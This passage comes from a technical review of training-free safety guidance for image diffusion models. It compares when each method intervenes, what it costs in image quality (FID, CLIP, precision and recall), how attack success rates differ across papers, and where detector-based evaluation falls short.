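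Detection doesn't always have to happen as late as it does in *TIDIER*, since FlowGuard's classifier was already fairly accurate at step 20 of 50. *TIDIER* may need to check later because hateful meaning depends on small details that appear late, or because its detector is less robust to noise. Either way, the repair begins 36% of the way through the run, near the point where Ban and colleagues found that negative prompts stop working.

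Intervening late is also less effective in text diffusion models. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 59.3% of the time when the defence checked for harm a quarter of the way through generation, and 76% when it checked only at the end. Most of that increase came from delaying the check to the three-quarter point. These models use masking instead of noise, so the percentages do not apply to image models.

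### Letting the run set the timing

Some recent methods use the state of the run, not a fixed window, to decide when to intervene. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* compares, at each step, how the user's prompt changes the noise prediction with how a description of the harm changes it. Once the cosine between the two changes passes a threshold, guidance switches on and stays on until the end. This keeps guidance from repeatedly switching on and off, but exact guidance would fade as the run became safe. In the pixel example, the denoiser correction falls from 0.40 to 0.002.

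*ASCG* (2026) decides at every step whether to apply guidance. It scores the evidence for a harmful class in the compressed image, converts the score to a percentile relative to its training data, and applies guidance when the result exceeds 0.1. Because this threshold is a percentile rather than a probability of harm, guidance would be on at about nine steps in ten if the evidence in a run were distributed as it was in training. *ASCG* can use such a low threshold because it changes only selected regions of the image, and it tightens the selection as the run goes on.

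In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, a small trained policy sets the intervention strength once every few steps. Its reward combines feedback on unfinished images, weighted by step, with a score for the finished image and a penalty for intervening. *Decoupled Safety Control* also bases the timing of intervention on the current image, except at the end of every run, when the intervention fades out on a fixed schedule.

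This kind of rule matters most for distilled models, which take only a few steps. In a four-step model, the first step alone covers more of the denoising process than the Safe Denoiser's whole window. Guo and Du's method varies the strength within each step, across network layers and image regions, according to how strongly each region attends to the negative prompt.

*Adaptive Diffusion Guidance via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) gives a theory of guidance for ordinary prompts in which the weight may depend on the step, the current image and the prompt. One theorem relates the weight to how confident an ideal classifier becomes, along the guided run, that the image fits the prompt. Another shows that this kind of guidance keeps the sampler within the set of images that fit the prompt. To apply the second result to safety, we would need a prompt that describes exactly the acceptable images.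 Such a prompt would have to say what the images must not contain, and text encoders handle negation badly.

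## Side effects on image quality and the limits of the measurements

On harmless prompts, exact conditioning would change almost nothing because almost every image is already safe. A method's FID and CLIP score on these prompts should therefore match those of the unprotected model. A fall in FID on these prompts is as much a departure from exact conditioning as a rise, even though a fall usually counts as an improvement.

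### Everyday captions

The table gives results for Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 10,000 COCO captions, with FID measured against real photographs.

| Method | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| SLD | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 36.59 | 29.10 |
| SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | 36.83 | 28.13 |
| SLD + Decoupled Safety Control | 32.68 | 28.65 |
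| SAFREE | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 22.55 | 30.66 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 23.73 | 30.36 |
| SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control | 20.95 | 30.36 |

The results for the unprotected model, SLD and SAFREE are identical to the last digit in the tests of the Safe Denoiser, the tests by Kim, Kim and Park, and *Decoupled Safety Control*, so they count as one measurement of each method rather than three independent ones.

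SLD reduces image quality by far the most. It raises FID by 11.4 and lowers the CLIP score by 2.1, which leaves both scores worse than those of the retraining method ESD (FID 27.38, CLIP score 30.59). SAFREE hardly changes FID and lowers the CLIP score by 0.4. All three add-ons bring SAFREE's FID below that of the unprotected model but lower the CLIP score further. By these measures, images made with SAFREE and the add-ons resemble real photographs more closely as a group than the unprotected model's images do, but match their captions less well.

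### How FID can improve

The most likely explanation is the unprotected model's high prompt weight, which makes images fit their prompts better but also more alike. Real photographs vary more, so this lack of variety worsens the FID score. The Safe Denoiser's developers argue that their correction restores some of the variety, and they observed more of it among images from the same prompt.

FID does not distinguish useful variety from random noise. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has a standard deviation of 1 in real photographs and 0.7 in the model's images, with equal means, FID is 0.09. If a safety method then adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.57 to every image's feature, the standard deviation rises to 0.90 and FID improves to 0.01.

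A lower prompt weight would also tend to reduce FID and the CLIP score together, as SAFREE's add-ons do. The published tables lack a useful control: the unprotected model with its prompt weight lowered until its CLIP score matches the protected model's. If that model's FID fell just as far, the improvement could not be attributed to the safety method.

FID's Gaussian approximation hides other changes. *FLD+* (2024), which proposes a different metric, gives the example of a single Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians with the same overall mean and covariance. The two distributions differ, but the FID between them is 0. A safety method could likewise change the distribution of generated images without changing FID, as long as the mean and covariance of their features stayed the same.

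Small samples can also overestimate FID, and a reliable value usually needs more than 50,000 images, according to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021). *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) adds that the size of this bias can depend on the model, so comparisons at the same sample size can still rank models wrongly. Results in *Decoupled Safety Control* hint that the bias differs between methods. Going from 10,000 captions to the full 30,000 lowered FID by 3.8 with SAFREE but by 6.1 with SLD, from 32.68 to 26.54, while CLIP scores rose by only 0.1 and 0.4. The FID gap of 2.8 between Safety-Guided Flow and Decoupled Safety Control on SAFREE is smaller than either drop.

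### Separating quality from variety

FID combines image quality and variety into one score, while precision and recall measure them separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region of feature space occupied by real images, and low precision suggests broken or unnatural images. Recall is the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones, and low recall suggests missing variety.

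Kim, Kim and Park measured image quality and diversity in their early-stopping test, which used Stable Diffusion 3 and ImageNet classes. Sparse repellency at its stronger setting, applied throughout the run, raised both measures of diversity, with recall going from 0.139 to 0.300 and the Vendi score from 2.88 to 5.56. But precision fell from 0.883 to 0.530, so much of the added variety came from images unlike any real photograph. Safety-Guided Flow with early stopping reduced precision much less, to 0.836. It raised the Vendi score to 3.08 but lowered recall slightly, to 0.135.

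The test that removed female faces shows similar damage from sparse repellency. It measured FID against photographs of men, which is the right reference set because exact conditioning would have produced only male faces. The unprotected model had an FID of 109.07, the Safe Denoiser 96.57 and sparse repellency 130.52. Sparse repellency removed slightly more of the female faces than the Safe Denoiser, which should have lowered its FID, but visible artifacts raised it by more.

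Precision, recall and FID don't measure whether an image shows what the user asked for. They pool all the images before comparing them, so a good picture of a lamp is not penalized when the request was for a teapot. When the Safe Denoiser removed Chihuahuas from an ImageNet model, accuracy on the other classes collapsed, as described earlier, but precision fell only from 0.72 to 0.62 and recall from 0.63 to 0.58.

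### Distance from the model's own images

*Concept Removal Guidance* measures FID against images from the unprotected model instead of real photographs, and uses only 1,000 COCO captions. SAFREE scores 55.79 there and 25.29 in the table above, but the two scores measure different things and cannot be converted into each other.

| Method, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | FID from the unprotected model's images | CLIP score |
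|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | – | 31.10 |
| SLD medium | 57.09 | 30.83 |
| SLD strong | 58.49 | 30.11 |
| SLD maximum | 62.59 | 29.31 |
| SAFREE | 55.79 | 31.11 |
| Safe Text Embedding Guidance | 65.37 | 29.53 |
| Negative prompting | 51.74 | 30.49 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG) | 55.97 | 30.79 |
| Concept Removal Guidance (CRG) | 36.05 | 30.85 |

The original model's images are the better reference here, since exact conditioning should reproduce that model's behavior on harmless prompts. But a high FID against them doesn't prove damage, because a slight push early in a run can produce a different picture of equal quality. Two independent sets of 1,000 images from the same model would also have a nonzero FID. The comparison doesn't include a second unprotected run with fresh noise, which would show how large this effect is.

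With a temperature of 0.5 and a scale of 10, DNG did very little to stop the MMA-Diffusion attacks. It let through 87.6% of them, compared with 94.9% with no protection. Its CLIP score was 31.38, slightly above the unprotected model's, but its FID was still 52.94. FID scores in the fifties may therefore mean mostly that the images are different rather than worse.

CRG's lower FID probably reflects how many images stay within its limit and are therefore left unchanged. Lowering that limit from 45 to 0 raised FID from 31.16 to 52.05 and reduced the CLIP score from 30.99 to 30.42. Raising the multiplier on its correction from 1.4 to 2.2 gave nearly the same protection on MMA-Diffusion with a smaller rise in FID, from 32.47 to 40.43. An operator who wants more protection on these prompts would do better to strengthen the correction on images CRG already flags than to flag more images.

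Negative prompting has no such limit. In the five-prompt test described earlier, an irrelevant negative prompt changed images almost as much as a relevant one. The COCO evaluation repeats that test on a larger scale, because its negative prompt is a list of nudity terms and its captions describe everyday scenes. Negative prompting lowered the CLIP score by 0.61, while CRG lowered it by 0.25 using the same terms. On PartiPrompts, a set of 1,632 more varied prompts, the losses were 0.63 and 0.15.

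### Harmless images close to the forbidden ones

COCO captions are an easy test of side effects because few of them come close to anything harmful, so a method with a sensible threshold can stay off for most of them. Prompts about swimwear, surgery or classical painting are a harder test, and errors in the estimated probability of harm do more damage there.

*Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) tests how methods that edit the model affect harmless phrases close to harmful concepts. ChatGPT supplied ten such phrases for each of seven kinds of harm, including "gut-wrenching laughter" and "burning desire". The study measured how far each edit moved these phrases, or the images made from them, towards what the model produces with no prompt. Across three editing methods, the harmless phrases moved by 13.5 to 17.5 points on average and the harmful concepts by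 12.8 to 18.3, so the edits hardly distinguished between the two. In one example, a text encoder edited to remove violence turned a picture of a boy into one of a dog, apparently because the prompt mentioned red, which is closely related to blood.

Vice and colleagues assign SLD a disruption score of zero because it does not change the model's weights. They did not measure its disruption, and the COCO results show that SLD alters harmless images considerably. Their index weights safety and disruption equally, and with the assumed zero, SLD's strong preset scores 93.3 and the best edited model 79.6. If SLD disrupted harmless phrases as much as the most disruptive of the three edits, it would still lead with 84.5, but by a smaller margin. Running SLD on the same phrases could check the assumed zero.

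*Concept Removal Guidance* reports a test of guidance on artistic styles, which tried to remove Van Gogh's style while keeping those of Picasso, Warhol, Caravaggio and Rembrandt. GPT-4o and 30 people judged the results. Each person saw 100 images per method, without knowing which method produced them, and had to choose one of the five artists.

| Method | Van Gogh recognised, GPT-4o | Other styles recognised, GPT-4o | Van Gogh recognised, people | Other styles recognised, people |
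|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 80% | 90% | 84% | 80% |
| SAFREE | 40% | 74% | 42% | 81% |
| Negative prompting | 40% | 74% | 38% | 82% |
| DNG | 15% | 70% | 30% | 72% |
| CRG | 10% | 78% | 26% | 82% |

Measured by GPT-4o, every method damaged the other four styles, but the human judges found damage only with DNG. The human figures for Van Gogh also need a different baseline, because a judge who sees no recognisable style still has to pick an artist and will pick Van Gogh about one time in five. CRG's 26% is therefore close to complete removal. The judges agreed with each other on 68% of pairs.

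Other automatic judges disagree even more. After SAFREE, Gemini 2.5 Flash still recognised Van Gogh in 25% of the images meant to show his style, and Qwen3-VL in 85%. The measured harm to neighbouring concepts also depends heavily on the judge. In a test that removed Brad Pitt from SDXL and tried to keep four other actors, GPT-4o-mini recognised the other actors in 93% of the original images and 71% to 76% of the protected ones, while Qwen3-VL recognised them in 100% and 93% to 96%.

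Carvajal Reyes and colleagues measured image quality with a learned predictor of aesthetic scores, trained on human preferences. On 500 harmless COCO prompts, guidance away from "violence and nudity" lowered the average score only from 5.08 to 5.07, and the match between image and prompt was practically unchanged. The version with four separate concepts, which removed more nudity, lowered the score to 5.00. The threshold in their method probably explains these small losses.

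On the I2P prompts the loss was larger, 0.34 to 0.40 points. These results are difficult to interpret because the method is meant to cause part of the change. A picture that leaves out the harmful content described in its prompt should match that prompt less well. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues also suspect that the aesthetic predictor gives higher scores to explicit images, in which case removing nudity would lower the score even if the new picture were just as well made.

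### How far attack success rates compare

Safety figures have the same problem as quality figures. Attack success rates often differ between the Safe Denoiser tests and the CRG tests, even though both use Stable Diffusion v1.4, 50 sampling steps and NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6. The ranges for the CRG tests cover three versions of Ring-A-Bell and, for SLD, also the medium, strong and maximum presets.

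| Prompt set | Method | Safe Denoiser tests | CRG tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Unprotected | 79.7% | 89.5–92.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell | SLD | 48.1% | 68.5–95.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell | SAFREE | 27.8% | 36.8–52.6% |
| UnlearnDiff | Unprotected | 80.9% | 65.5% |
| UnlearnDiff | SLD | 62.9% | 50.7–68.3% |
| UnlearnDiff | SAFREE | 35.3% | 27.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Unprotected | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| MMA-Diffusion | SLD | 88.1% | 88.5–94.5% |
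| MMA-Diffusion | SAFREE | 60.1% | 61.1% |

The two comparisons report nearly the same rates on MMA-Diffusion, so the detector and the sampler are unlikely to be the main cause of the differences elsewhere. The choice of prompts is a more likely cause, since even the unprotected model's rates differ by 10 to 15 points on the other two sets. The preset used for SLD also matters. SLD's CLIP score of 29.28 in the first comparison is close to the maximum preset's 29.31 in the second, which suggests a similar strength. But the maximum preset still let through 68.5% to 80.0% of the Ring-A-Bell attacks, far above the 48.1% in the first comparison. MMA-Diffusion is therefore the best starting point for comparing methods across papers, and small differences on Ring-A-Bell deserve little weight.

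### One detector for most results

Nearly all the nudity results rely on NudeNet, and some of the methods also use it. *Decoupled Safety Control* provides the best check on NudeNet because it applied three more classifiers to the same MMA-Diffusion images that NudeNet and the human annotators mentioned earlier had labeled. Two of the three, ShieldGemma2 and Llama Guard 4, are general-purpose safety classifiers.

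| Judge | SLD + Safety-Guided Flow | SLD + Decoupled Safety Control | SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 16.7% |
| Q16 | 31.2% | 18.1% | 43.7% | 17.4% |
| ShieldGemma2 | 43.1% | 12.8% | 51.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2% | 12.1% | 48.7% | 6.9% |
| People | 44.1% | 15.3% | 47.9% | 13.1% |

All five judges rank the four methods in the same order, but the size of the differences varies by judge. With SAFREE, Safety-Guided Flow lets through 2.5 times as many unsafe images as Decoupled Safety Control according to NudeNet, 3.7 times as many according to people, and 7 times as many according to ShieldGemma2.

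Compared with human raters, NudeNet undercounts nudity in images from both versions of Safety-Guided Flow, but not in images from either version of Decoupled Safety Control. This may be because NudeNet was also used to select the stored images that Safety-Guided Flow avoids, the same overlap noted for the Safe Denoiser. Four versions are too few to establish this, but the possibility is a good reason to score a method with a detector that wasn't used to build it.

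A second detector can reverse a conclusion. When Carvajal Reyes and colleagues guided images away from the concepts in Stable Diffusion's own safety filter, Q16 flagged more images than before, but NudeNet's detections on I2P fell from 15.9% to 6.6%. Measured with NudeNet alone, this variant would have looked like a clear success. The study ran NudeNet at its default threshold of 0.2, so its percentages are not comparable with those measured at 0.6.

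### Results from a 2022 model

Most of these figures come from Stable Diffusion v1.4, released in 2022, and the few results on newer models show that they do not carry over well. On v1.4, CRG's FID from the original images was almost 16 points better than negative prompting's. On SDXL the two were nearly equal, at 44.77 and 44.81. CRG also had no image quality advantage on Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, where SAFREE, negative prompting, DNG and CRG all scored between 34.1 and 37.1 and DNG was slightly ahead. CRG kept its safety advantage on two of the three attack sets used with that model.

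The paper that introduced Decoupled Safety Control reports that, on Stable Diffusion 3, the method has an FID of 17.54 against real photographs and a CLIP score of 30.82, compared with 22.99 and 31.24 for SAFREE alone. The SAFREE figures match those from the Safe Denoiser tests, which used 10,000 images, but the description of the newer test refers to the full set of 30,000 captions. If the FID of 17.54 comes from 30,000 images, the larger sample could account for much of the improvement, since a larger sample also lowered FID on v1.4.

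*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* cites recent findings that the Inception network, which supplies FID's features, poorly represents the content of images from modern text-to-image models, and that FID can disagree with human judgement. None of the quality comparisons above covers video, where a correction that changes from frame to frame could cause flicker that single-image scores would not detect.
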